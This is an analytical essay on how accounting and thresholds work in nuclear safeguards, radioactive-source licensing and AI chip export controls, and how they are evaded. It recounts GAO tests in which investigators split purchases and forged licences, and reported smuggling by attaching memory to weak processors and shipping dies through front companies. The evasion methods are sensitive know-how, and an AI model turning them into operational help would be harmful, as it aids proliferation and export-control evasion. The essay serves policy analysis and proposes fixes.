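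The inspector also needs access to every item. If all 1,000 missing servers are listed in a hall that the operator keeps locked, 300 checks elsewhere will not reveal that any are missing. The servers must also stay in place during the inspection, or staff could move the same ones from hall to hall ahead of her. The sample, like any total taken from the list, leaves out servers that nobody recorded.

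Finally, fakes must not be able to pass the test. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of recognising it. If each false server has a 50% chance of passing, the chance that the same 300 checks expose at least one falls from 95% to about 78%. If the fakes always pass, even checking all 100,000 servers will expose none of them.

### Taking part of an item

Counting also fails when someone takes only part of an item. A fuel assembly with some of its rods missing still counts as one assembly and still has the right identification number. The radiation detector, one of the two pool instruments, confirms only that spent fuel is present, so an assembly that still has most of its rods might well pass.

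The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of discrepancy between an item and its record. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of it remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. If a thief leaves the records unchanged, the only way to detect the loss is to measure the item and compare the result with the declared amount.

The three kinds call for different tests. Take a store with 200 cans of plutonium powder, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium (invented figures), from which someone has removed 8 kilograms in all:

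| Taken from each affected can | Cans affected | Cans to check for 90% detection | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 88 | Is there plutonium in the can? |
| Half | 8 | 51 | Weighing, or a radiation measurement with an uncertainty of 1–10% |
| 5% | 80 | 6 | Laboratory analysis with an uncertainty of 0.1–1% |

If a thief takes a little material from each of many cans, an inspector is more likely to sample an affected can but less likely to notice that material is missing from it. Since the inspector does not know in advance whether to expect this or a larger theft from a few cans, the IAEA can divide its sample among two or three measurement methods and keep the number of the most precise measurements as low as possible.

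Partial defects are manageable at ordinary reactors because the fuel pellets are inside welded rods, the rods are fixed in an assembly, and operators seldom have reason to take an assembly apart. Item accounting works there largely because the assembly is both the unit in the accounts and the unit that people handle.

### Fuel in hundreds of thousands of pieces

Fuel for a pebble-bed reactor comes from the manufacturer in separate spheres, or pebbles, about 6 centimetres across. In the design that Kovacic and colleagues use as an example, a pebble weighs about 200 grams and contains 7–9 grams of uranium.

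Pebbles move through the reactor while it runs, and each usually passes through several times. When a pebble comes out, the plant checks it for damage and measures its burnup, which is the energy its fuel has released per tonne. If the pebble is still usable, it goes back in. Otherwise it goes to a spent fuel canister.

Tracking each pebble would be impractical with present designs. A plant has hundreds of thousands of pebbles at any time and may handle millions over its life, and most designs do not number them individually. Nobody can know a pebble's path through the core or its position in it. Pebbles with different enrichments look the same, and so do the plain graphite pebbles that some plants mix in. In *A Safeguards Perspective on Pebble Bed Modular Reactors (PBMR)*, Méndez Torres, Kim and colleagues at the IAEA (2023) call keeping track of thousands of moving pebbles "a daunting task".

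*Nuclear Material Control and Accountancy Approach for Pebble Fueled Reactors* (Gariazzo, Chojnowski and Chirayath, 2021) describes a prototype device that would distinguish between types of used pebble. It would help keep graphite pebbles out of the fuel count, but it would not identify individual pebbles.

For the IAEA's main purpose, however, a single pebble hardly matters. Kovacic and colleagues calculated that a spent pebble would contain 0.1242 grams of plutonium on average. One significant quantity is therefore:

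8,000 g ÷ 0.1242 g = about 64,400 spent pebbles

A fresh pebble with 9 grams of uranium enriched to 9.6% contains 0.864 grams of uranium-235, so about 86,800 of them would reach the 75-kilogram significant quantity.

US rules against theft are much stricter. Plants that handle uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% must be able to detect the removal of 200 grams of plutonium or 300 grams of uranium-235. Kovacic and colleagues estimated that this equals about 1,600 spent pebbles or 350 fresh ones, although they were unsure whether the limit would apply to pebble-bed reactors. Someone could also use even one spent pebble to expose people to radiation, because it is as radioactive as the sources in the two most tightly controlled US categories.

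The sampling rule gives very different answers for these three losses. For a stock of 400,000 spent pebbles (an invented round number):

| Loss to detect | Spent pebbles | Random checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| One significant quantity of plutonium | 64,400 | 19 |
| 200 grams of plutonium | 1,600 | 749 |
| One pebble | 1 | 380,000 |

Lack of access to the pebbles is a bigger obstacle to sampling than their large number. An inspector could easily measure nineteen pebbles picked at random, but she cannot reach into a running core, and pebbles in a closed canister are almost as hard to reach. Sampling is no use for detecting the loss of a single pebble, so the plant would need a reliable count at every point where pebbles enter or leave.

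### Accounts that mix both methods

Specialists disagree on whether pebbles are items. Boyer, Beddingfield and colleagues, in *Pebble Bed Modular Reactor Safeguards*, treat the fuel as bulk material and conclude that the IAEA's approaches for existing reactors do not suit it. A preliminary report from Idaho National Laboratory, where two of that paper's authors worked, reaches the same conclusion. Méndez Torres and colleagues also find pebble bed reactors closer to bulk plants. Kovacic and colleagues place pebbles between items and bulk material, because they are separate objects that a machine can count but have no individual identities.

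*High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactor with Pebble Fuel*, a paper on China's pebble-bed reactor, describes the fuel as bulk material during delivery and storage, but as items inside the reactor. The Oak Ridge proposal by Kovacic and colleagues does almost the reverse, treating the fuel as items in storage and as something like bulk material in the reactor. Both base the accounts on the number of pebbles, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Kovacic and Gibb's slides on the Oak Ridge work, *MC&A for Pebble Bed Reactors* (2023), summarise material control and accounting (MC&A) at these plants as being "about counting pebbles".

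Under the Oak Ridge proposal, fresh pebbles arrive in sealed drums of about 350. Each drum is an item, and the records list the pebbles inside as pieces. If the plant trusts the delivery process, it checks the serial numbers on the drum and seal and accepts the fuel factory's figures. If it has doubts, it can open drums, count the pebbles and measure some or all of them. About 250 full drums would make up a significant quantity.

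Once the pebbles enter the reactor, they become material in process. The account records how many have gone in and their total mass, but not where each one is. The plant records the uranium used up and the plutonium produced only when the pebbles leave for storage.

Spent pebbles go into steel canisters, which the operator would probably weld shut. Each canister is again an item. A canister of 2,000 pebbles would contain about 248 grams of plutonium, so a thief would need 33 canisters for a significant quantity. The 400,000 pebbles in the earlier example would fill 200 canisters. If 33 of them were empty or false, an inspector would have to check 18 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The canisters give her the access she lacked with loose pebbles, provided that the welds or seals are intact and she can test the contents from outside.

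Broken pebbles are more difficult to account for this way. The plant would collect the pieces in a separate container, but it may be hard to tell how much nuclear material they contain or whether some fragments are still in the machinery. Kovacic and colleagues expect few differences between the records and the actual stock, but they leave open whether the reactor count will always match the records.

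The plutonium figure for each canister also needs checking, because it comes from a computer model. Kovacic and colleagues recommend comparing the model with laboratory analysis of used pebbles. The plant could also check the figure against its burnup measurements, which must be fast enough for it to decide whether each pebble that comes out should go back into the reactor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Burnup Monitoring for Pebble Bed Reactor Systems* considers three techniques for measuring burnup, one based on gamma rays and two on neutrons.

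Kovacic and colleagues think that measuring every pebble could in theory make these accounts more accurate than those of ordinary reactors. In *Assessing a Comprehensive Material Control and Accounting Approach for Safeguarding Pebble-fueled Reactors*, Gariazzo and Chirayath (2023) caution that burnup may not give a precise mass of material usable in a bomb. Moderate errors would be tolerable for a store of this size. The 200 canisters would contain about 50 kilograms of plutonium, so a systematic error of 1% would be half a kilogram, and an error would have to reach about 16% to equal a significant quantity.

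Regulators had not yet settled how to treat such accounts when the Oak Ridge report came out in December 2023. Kovacic, Gibbs and Scott (2020) had drafted a plan for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Model MC&A Plan for Pebble Bed Reactors*, but it was unclear whether the NRC would accept an approach based only on its guidance for existing reactors. That guidance relies on counting large assemblies, and the new plants would also use more highly enriched fuel. IAEA staff recommend that designers discuss safeguards with the agency before construction, while they can still change the plant.

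## When does splitting a quantity get around a threshold?

Accounting protects only recorded goods. Most controls exempt small quantities because paperwork for every gram or chip would burden ordinary users for little benefit. A buyer who wants a large amount can try splitting it into purchases that each stay below the threshold.

Splitting a quantity gets around a threshold when the buyer can recombine the parts, each part is easy to get, and nobody adds them up. For example, if a shop sells each customer at most two packets of painkillers, a customer can buy two more next door, because tablets from different packets can be combined, a second visit takes little effort, and the shops do not compare their sales. The limit may still do some good if the next shop is an hour away, so the number of purchases needed and the difficulty of each one also matter.

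### Counting the purchases

Call the amount the buyer wants Q, and the most that anyone can buy without triggering the control q. The number of purchases is:

n = Q ÷ q, rounded up

If each purchase brings an extra cost k, such as the cost of setting up another company, splitting costs n × k in total. If each purchase also has a chance p of discovery, and these chances are independent, then:

chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

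| Purchases needed | Chance of at least one discovery if p is 5% | Value of p needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 78% |
| 11 | 43% | 24% |
| 50 | 92% | 6% |
| 101 | 99% | 3% |

A threshold just below the dangerous amount is therefore the hardest to protect against splitting. The buyer needs only two purchases, so the authorities would have to detect nearly four in five such purchases to be reasonably sure of catching at least one. With a threshold a hundred times lower, the buyer would need so many purchases that even weak checks would probably detect at least one.

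These figures overstate how well the authorities would do, though. A forged document that fools one seller will probably fool the next, so the chances of discovery are not really independent. One discovery also doesn't always end the scheme. Someone who needs fifty purchases and loses one is only 2% short, and at a 5% risk per purchase, about 53 attempts would on average yield the 50. Discovering one purchase is therefore useful mainly if it leads investigators to the others.

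### Radioactive sources

The best-documented case of splitting concerns radioactive sources in the United States. These are small amounts of radioactive material, often sealed in a capsule, that hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to sterilise instruments or look for flaws in welds. Terrorists might use one in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In many scenarios such a bomb would kill few people, but the cleanup would be expensive.

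The IAEA ranks amounts of each radioactive material in five categories. The yardstick is the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury, written here as D:

| Category | Amount | US checks on a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 D or more | National tracking, and the seller must verify the buyer's licence |
| 2 | 10 D to 1,000 D | The same |
| 3 | D to 10 D | No national tracking, and a copy of the licence can be enough |
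| 4 and 5 | Less than D | The same as category 3 |

The United States uses item-level accounting for category 1 and 2 radioactive sources. Since 2009 the National Source Tracking System has recorded each source's serial number, model, radioactivity and address, and licence holders must report a transaction by the end of the next business day. The seller must also confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online verification system. The regulator is either the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or an "agreement state", which has taken over the licensing of certain radioactive materials from the NRC.

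The boundary between categories 2 and 3 is vulnerable to splitting because a source of just under 10 D is in category 3, and two of them together are in category 2. A buyer would need at least 101 such sources to reach category 1.

### The covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tried three times to get around a threshold by splitting a quantity. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the first two attempts. In 2007 its investigators set up fictitious companies with post office boxes for addresses and obtained a genuine licence for less than a category 3 quantity. They then altered the licence and got two suppliers to promise them devices that together added up to category 3. Staff at a second regulator said they would visit the company before licensing it, and GAO withdrew its application there.

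By the next test, regulators visited unknown applicants as standard practice. GAO invented three companies, rented premises for them and applied for licences for a source just below category 2. It left the premises empty to see whether a visit would expose the companies as fake. Two of the three regulators refused. One could not confirm the invented work history of the company's radiation safety officer, and the other wanted to see the safety equipment in place first. The third accepted the company's promises and handed over a licence at the end of the visit.

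With that licence GAO obtained a signed commitment from one seller. It then altered the licence and found a second seller. According to the NRC, each source was 16 curies of americium-beryllium, so the two together came to 32 curies, a category 2 quantity. The NRC also pointed out that GAO never took possession of either source.

GAO went further in the test reported in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), in which its investigators forged a licence and so avoided the site visit. Two US sellers accepted the forged licence, took payment and shipped category 3 material, which the investigators sent back by refusing delivery. According to the NRC, the operation used five shell companies in four states. GAO concluded that someone could accumulate a category 2 quantity this way, but it did not claim that its own two shipments added up to one.

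One seller did catch the forgery. A foreign company that GAO had approached contacted the state regulator to check the licence, the state alerted the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase. No US rule required the seller to check, and it lost the sale by checking.

Investigators looking for weaknesses made a handful of attempts, so the tests cannot show how often a real buyer would succeed. The results are also weak evidence of which regulators are reliable. The regulator that issued the licence in the second test had satisfactory ratings in its latest review, while one of the two that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its staff.

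### A valid licence and a running total

In these tests, a call to the regulator exposed one fake licence and would probably have exposed the others, but such calls would not necessarily stop someone from splitting a quantity to get around a threshold.

Suppose a company has a genuine licence for one 16-curie source and shows it to two sellers. Both call the regulator, which confirms that the licence is valid. The regulator would have to know about the first sale to stop the second, but the national tracking system does not record category 3 sources such as these.

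According to GAO, a fully automatic check would also have to subtract what a licence holder already has from what its licence allows. NRC officials told GAO in 2016 that licences were too complex for this to be practical.

### One barrier, one total

The NRC adds up small sources in one situation, when someone could reach them all by breaching a single physical barrier. NRC's *10 CFR Part 37* defines such material as "aggregated" if the total is at least a category 2 quantity. Under *§ 37.3 Scope*, the NRC's security rules apply to anyone who has an aggregated category 1 or category 2 quantity at a site. Guidance on similar controls from NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, gives the locked door of a storage room as an example of a barrier.

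Two 16-curie sources in the same storeroom therefore fall under the stricter rules. If the company keeps them in separately locked rooms, and breaching any one barrier would not give access to both, each source counts on its own and neither reaches category 2.

This is a sensible way to plan for burglary, because a thief who breaks through one door gets only what is behind it. It protects much less against a fraudulent buyer, who has the keys to both rooms and doesn't intend to follow the security rules. The calculation also covers sources that are already on the site, which is too late to stop such a buyer from acquiring them.

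HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that GAO asked in 2019 for extra security wherever category 3 amounts of americium-241 at a single facility added up to category 1 or 2. Keeping the sources in separate rooms would no longer avoid the extra security, but sources at different facilities would still be counted separately.

### The NRC's response

After the second test, the NRC gave its own staff and state staff more training, and in 2019 it updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant. GAO accepts that this addressed one of its three 2016 recommendations. The visits would still miss a buyer who forges a licence, as in the later test, instead of applying for one.

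The NRC has barely changed its approach to adding up purchases. In 2009 its staff proposed tracking category 3 radioactive sources nationally, but the commissioners split two to two and the proposal failed. In its 2025 reply to GAO, the NRC confirmed that the commissioners had since decided against national tracking, and also against security requirements to prevent anyone from aggregating category 3 sources into a category 2 quantity.

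In December 2022 the staff drafted a more modest rule that would have made sellers verify category 3 licences with the regulator or through the online system. The commissioners tied two to two again, and the agency dropped the rule in April 2024 (NRC, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, 2024). Staff have since looked at adding QR codes and digital tokens to licences to make them harder to forge. But GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent in June of that year, said the NRC had still not added security features to ensure that buyers use only valid licences.

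The two agencies disagree mainly about how much material is dangerous. The NRC bases its security rules on the health effects of radiation, and cites a task force, mostly of federal agencies, that found no significant gaps in source security beyond those already being dealt with. On that view, a category 3 source matters little and the amount worth protecting is 10 D or more. GAO also counts economic damage. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved about one curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, and cost $156 million in clean-up and other expenses. It estimates that a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths from the evacuation and billions of dollars in losses.

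If GAO is right about the damage a single category 3 source could do, the threshold is too high and a terrorist would not need to split anything. Even if the NRC is right and one source matters less, there is still reason to count category 3 sources together, because two can add up to an amount that the NRC itself calls risk-significant.

The rules for the higher categories may soon become lighter. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposal published in April 2026, covers about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities. It would end the requirement to check weekly that category 2 material is still there. The NRC argues that companies handle many of these sources daily and would notice a loss, and that they must still detect and respond to unauthorised removal. The proposal would also end the ten-yearly repeat of background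 checks for staff with unescorted access. The final version is due on 31 March 2027, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline (2026).

The proposal lists no changes to how a buyer's licence is verified, so a fraudulent buyer would gain as much as before by staying in category 3. A licensed company that only wants to avoid the cost of the security rules would have less to gain from dividing its stock.

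### Limits on a country's total

Some treaties avoid the problem by limiting the total. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from inspection, but the agreement caps the amount exempted across the whole state at any one time. Dividing plutonium among a hundred laboratories therefore does not increase the amount that can be exempted. If the state wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material, it has to arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again.

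The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both approaches. It limits each state to a small total amount of the most dangerous chemicals, those on its Schedule 1, for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. For chemicals with wider industrial uses, it sets thresholds for individual plants, above which the state must declare the site. Three plants that each produce slightly less than the threshold would not trigger these declarations, even though together they produce almost three times that amount.

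The rules differ because the chemicals have different uses. Few places have a legitimate reason to hold a Schedule 1 chemical, so a national total is practical. Many ordinary factories handle industrial chemicals, and a threshold for each plant exempts small plants from the paperwork.

A national cap works because the state is the single accountable holder and has to know what is on its territory. The cap does not reveal stocks that the state hides or has not found. It also does not stop one laboratory from collecting everyone else's allowance, as long as the country stays within its limit.

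### Orders for AI chips

Export controls on chips usually can't rely on a fixed set of holders, because the buyers are companies and new companies are easy to create. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 to cover chips and model weights, included an exception for small orders. The exception limited the total processing performance (TPP) that each consignee, the company receiving the goods, could receive per year.

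That design blocked some forms of splitting. A buyer could not get more computing power by ordering a larger number of weaker chips, because the limit was in TPP rather than chips, or by dividing one large order into monthly ones, because the limit covered a whole year. But a limit for each consignee does not by itself stop a buyer from using several consignees.

Suppose that the limit is 2,000 chips a year (an invented figure) and someone wants 100,000:

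100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50 consignees

If setting up each company costs $100,000 and the chips are worth $500 million more to the buyer than the price paid (also invented), the 50 companies cost $5 million, or 1% of the gain. For cost alone to deter the buyer, n × k would have to exceed the gain, which I call V in the formula below:

q < Q × k ÷ V = 100,000 × $100,000 ÷ $500 million = 20 chips

A limit of 20 chips would also apply to many ordinary customers. An alternative is to make front companies harder to set up, for example by requiring evidence of real premises and business activity, much as regulators do before they license radioactive sources. Otherwise the control has to rely on discovering the front companies, and with 50 consignees that means tracing the whole group from one member.

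The exception was never really tested. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

A draft US rule of early 2026 would have set tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, but the government withdrew it. How easily a buyer could get around such tiers by splitting purchases depends on whether the rule counts chips per order, per company or across everything under one owner. If it counts them per order, a buyer could divide 200,000 chips into 200 orders of 1,000, or avoid only the top tier with two orders of 100,000. The two larger orders would be hard to overlook, since each would need a very large building and power supply. The lower threshold is easier to get around because orders of about 1,000 chips attract much less attention.

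Chips are also easy to recombine. The buyer can move them into one building or connect them over a network, and a limit on each chip's performance does not prevent this.

### Ways of adding up the parts

Common ownership tests treat all companies under the same parent as one buyer. In the chip example, 50 subsidiaries of one firm would share a single allowance of 2,000. These tests take little work to apply where company registers are reliable, and they suit large firms with a reputation to lose. They fail when the owners are front men with no formal connection to the real buyer, or when independent companies buy chips legally and later pass them on.

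The time window determines how long a purchase counts against the limit. If the allowance resets every January, a company can buy 2,000 chips in December and 2,000 more a few weeks later. A rolling window, like the one described earlier that covers graphite exports over any twelve months, prevents this. Under either system, a buyer can still get more by waiting until earlier purchases no longer count.

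Collecting a good slowly works better the longer the good stays useful. Iridium-192 loses half its radioactivity in about 74 days, so collecting it slowly is largely self-defeating. Americium-241, the material in GAO's second test, takes more than 400 years to lose half, so a short window is less safe for americium than for iridium. Chips keep working but fall behind newer models.

Shared purchase records deal most directly with buyers who go from one seller to another. If each seller had to enter a sale in a common register and wait for an answer, the second 16-curie order would have shown up as exceeding the company's limit. A system that accepts reports until the next business day could miss two sales on the same afternoon, so the register would have to reserve the amount before the seller ships anything. A new company starts with a clean record, so shared records work best together with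 tests that identify who owns the buyer.

With a lower threshold, a buyer has to make more purchases. If the NRC extended tracking and licence checks to category 3, the largest source outside the system would be just under D, and a buyer would need at least 11 of them to reach category 2 instead of two. In the earlier table, the chance of discovering each purchase would then have to be only 24%, rather than 78%, to give 95% confidence of discovering at least one. But two sources of just under D would still add up to category 3, which is roughly what GAO arranged in 2007. A lower threshold also brings in many more harmless purchases, which sellers and regulators have to process.

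## Do limits on single chips hold when chips are combined or taken apart?

US export controls on AI chips began with a limit on each chip rather than on each buyer. A limit of this kind settles how fast a permitted chip can be, but a buyer's total capacity depends on two other things as well:

total capacity = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed left when they work together

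A company allowed to buy one chip just under the limit can usually buy 10,000 of them. The limit can still restrain total computing power if it makes the extra chips expensive or makes them work together poorly, and BIS has tried both approaches.

### From slow connections to performance density

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could move at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. Training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so chips with slow connections spend more of their time waiting.

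A chip below either threshold escaped the rule. NVIDIA slowed the connection of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with its connection slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Its TPP was unchanged and still far above the TPP threshold.

BIS rewrote the definition in October 2023. The new version dropped the connection speed, kept the threshold for processing performance and added one for performance density, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The formula is:

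performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The strictest control now applied to any chip with either a TPP of at least 4,800 or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The stated purpose was to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one.

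Suppose that a designer divides an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, into equal smaller chips that keep its density of 19.4:

| Number of pieces | TPP of each | Over the 4,800 limit? | Over the density limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 3,958 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 1,759 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1,583 | No | No, because its TPP is below 1,600 |

The density test raises the number of permitted chips a buyer needs to replace one H100 from four to at least ten, and the buyer has to connect them all.

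A designer can also lower the density by getting less performance out of the same silicon. NVIDIA began selling the H20 in China in late 2023, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). By NVIDIA's specifications, the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is 15% of the H100's. Its silicon is the same size, so its density is 2.9.

For some chips below the main limits, exporters had to notify the US government before shipping. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this band a "gray zone". The H20 fell outside this band too, because for a chip of its density the band began at a TPP of 2,400.

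### How many slow chips replace a fast one?

The H200, a later version of the H100, has more memory and faster access to it, but the same TPP of 15,832. The number of H20s that match its processing power is:

15,832 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7

In practice the buyer needs more, because a larger group of chips loses more time to coordination. If the H20s lose 15% of their combined speed compared with a group of H200s (an invented figure), the number rises to 7.9. The following table scales this up to 1,000 H200s:

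| | 1,000 H200s | Matching H20s, no extra loss | Matching H20s, 15% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 6,686 | 7,866 |
| Servers with eight chips each | 125 | 836 | 984 |
| Power for the chips | 0.7 megawatts | 2.7 megawatts | 3.1 megawatts |
| Time between breakdowns, if a chip fails once in 50,000 hours (invented) | 50 hours | 7.5 hours | 6.4 hours |

Nearly eight times as many servers need network cables and switches. Each chip also does less of the calculation before it has to exchange results, so exchanges take up more of the total time. Breakdowns matter because a training job may have to restart from its last saved copy whenever a chip fails.

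The extra electricity is cheap compared with the chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an additional 2.4 megawatts costs about $1.7 million a year, while 1,000 H200s would cost tens of millions of dollars. Finding a site with enough power may be harder than paying for it. All these obstacles slow the buyer down, but they don't limit how much total computing power the buyer can assemble.

The exchange rate between chips also depends on the work they do. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* cites an estimate that the H200 has only about twice the performance of the H20. TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model must also repeatedly read the model's weights from memory. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H200 4,800, so six H20s match five H200s on that measure. A rule based on TPP alone would greatly understate the H20's capability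 for this kind of work.

### A chip limit with a cap on volume

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets limits on both arithmetic and memory. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced computing chips to China and Macau. It now decides case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. On AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit.

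Both limits apply to individual items. The rule also sets an aggregate limit, under which exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The rule's introduction applies the 50% to shipments, while its legal text applies it to total TPP. The two are equivalent for a single model whose specifications never change.

If US customers had received a million H200s and 400,000 MI325Xs (invented figures), up to 500,000 H200s and 200,000 MI325Xs could go to China. Each product has its own allowance, so every new model that fits under the item limits adds to the total. Each allowance also grows over time, because it is based on all US shipments from the product's launch to the date of the licence application.

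BIS says its conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A percentage cap suits that aim better than a fixed number because it moves with the US market. It is less suited to keeping any one Chinese company below a dangerous level of capacity, because a single buyer could take the whole allowance unless BIS refused its licence on other grounds. The cap also does not cover smuggled chips or chips made in China.

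An independent US laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves, but it may choose a sample from each batch to test. Sampling works well here because an exporter who understated a chip model's speed would probably have done so for every chip, so a handful of tests would reveal it. But if only 1% of a batch of 10,000 were faster than declared, the laboratory would need nearly 300 tests for a 95% chance of finding one, much as with the missing servers.

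So far the cap seems to have mattered less than politics. The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet firms obtained about 10,000 chips each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. But the Chinese government restricted imports, and in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission. Each chip is under the item limits, but together they equal about 600,000 H100s in processing power, or 4% of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated in January.

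CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that on 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper series, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the previous quarter, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that some of that may have been for products other than H200s.

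Congress may soon write part of the item limit into law. In early December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell, one generation after the H200.

### Memory attached to a weak processor

A buyer can also get around a limit on finished chips by acquiring their parts. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. US controls on AI hardware concentrated on processors until BIS added HBM in December 2024, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains.

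The new control covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped separately but, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*, exempted HBM already packaged with a processor. The article describes brokers who have HBM attached to cheap, weak processors, declare the packages under the processor's classification and have the HBM removed in China. The account is anonymous, no agency has confirmed it, and IBTimes UK says it could not verify the claims.

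The price of memory at least gives smugglers a motive to remove it from AI chips. An HBM3E stack reportedly sold for about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. An AI chip needs six to eight stacks, so its memory would cost $24,000 to $32,000. At those prices, a smuggler can afford to throw away the processor and ruin some of the memory.

The gap comes from classifying a package by one of its parts. A customs declaration may list the processor's TPP accurately and still be useless, because the buyer wants the memory. An item-level record has the same weakness. The package could be traced by serial number to its declared buyer, but the memory could no longer be traced once someone took the package apart.

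The December 2024 rule therefore addresses the export of loose memory but, if the reports are right, not the export of memory in a package. The January 2026 memory limit counts all the memory in a package, but it applies only to chips already controlled because of their processing performance, so it does not cover packages with a weak processor.

BIS could close the gap by treating packaged HBM like standalone HBM, but this would also cover ordinary products that contain it. A narrower test would compare a package's memory bandwidth with its TPP, since a designer has little commercial reason to put the most expensive memory beside a very slow processor. Memory makers could apply a version of this test themselves by asking why a company that designs cheap processors is ordering so much of their best memory.

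### Dies that have not yet become chips

In the other case, the parts left the factory before becoming a finished chip. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, to a customer's design. A separate company often then packages the die, adding memory and connections.

The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made dies for the Chinese company Sophgo that turned out to be for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips. Huawei is subject to US export restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. He calls Sophgo a front company and says Huawei obtained millions of dies through it in 2023 and 2024.

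The export limits apply to the performance of a finished chip. When a foundry ships bare dies, there is no finished chip to test, and before 2025 the foundry could rely on what the customer told it about the specifications and the final user. A customer who misstated both could get a restricted design made as if it were unrestricted. Counting the dies carefully would not have prevented this, because a die can be counted correctly even when its description is false.

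BIS responded with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any chip made with a 14- or 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip, unless it qualifies for an exemption. A chip can qualify based on who designed it or because a trusted packaging company confirms what the finished product is.

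If a packaging company confirms the finished chip's transistor count or performance, that ties the die to it. The control then no longer depends on the designer's word, but its weak point becomes the list of trusted companies.

For a time it was also unclear whether the presumption still applied everywhere. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar wrote that this left doubt about whether foundries could send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without these checks, but that foundries had generally kept to the requirements. Among other remedies, he proposed formally cancelling the rule and restoring the worldwide requirement in a separate provision.

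BIS did roughly that in November 2026. Its new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packaging company transfers certain advanced chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. The rule also burdens some honest firms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers with headquarters in some friendly countries, notably Israel, cannot become authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

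### Limits on a group of chips

A limit on the combined capacity of a group of chips, whatever their model, removes the advantage of substituting many slow chips for a few fast ones. The November 2026 rule contains such a limit, aimed at rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that companies in China could not buy the best chips but had seemed able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere.

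An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the control can also apply after delivery, if a data centre that already has the chips later starts to provide such access. In H100s, the limit is:

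12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

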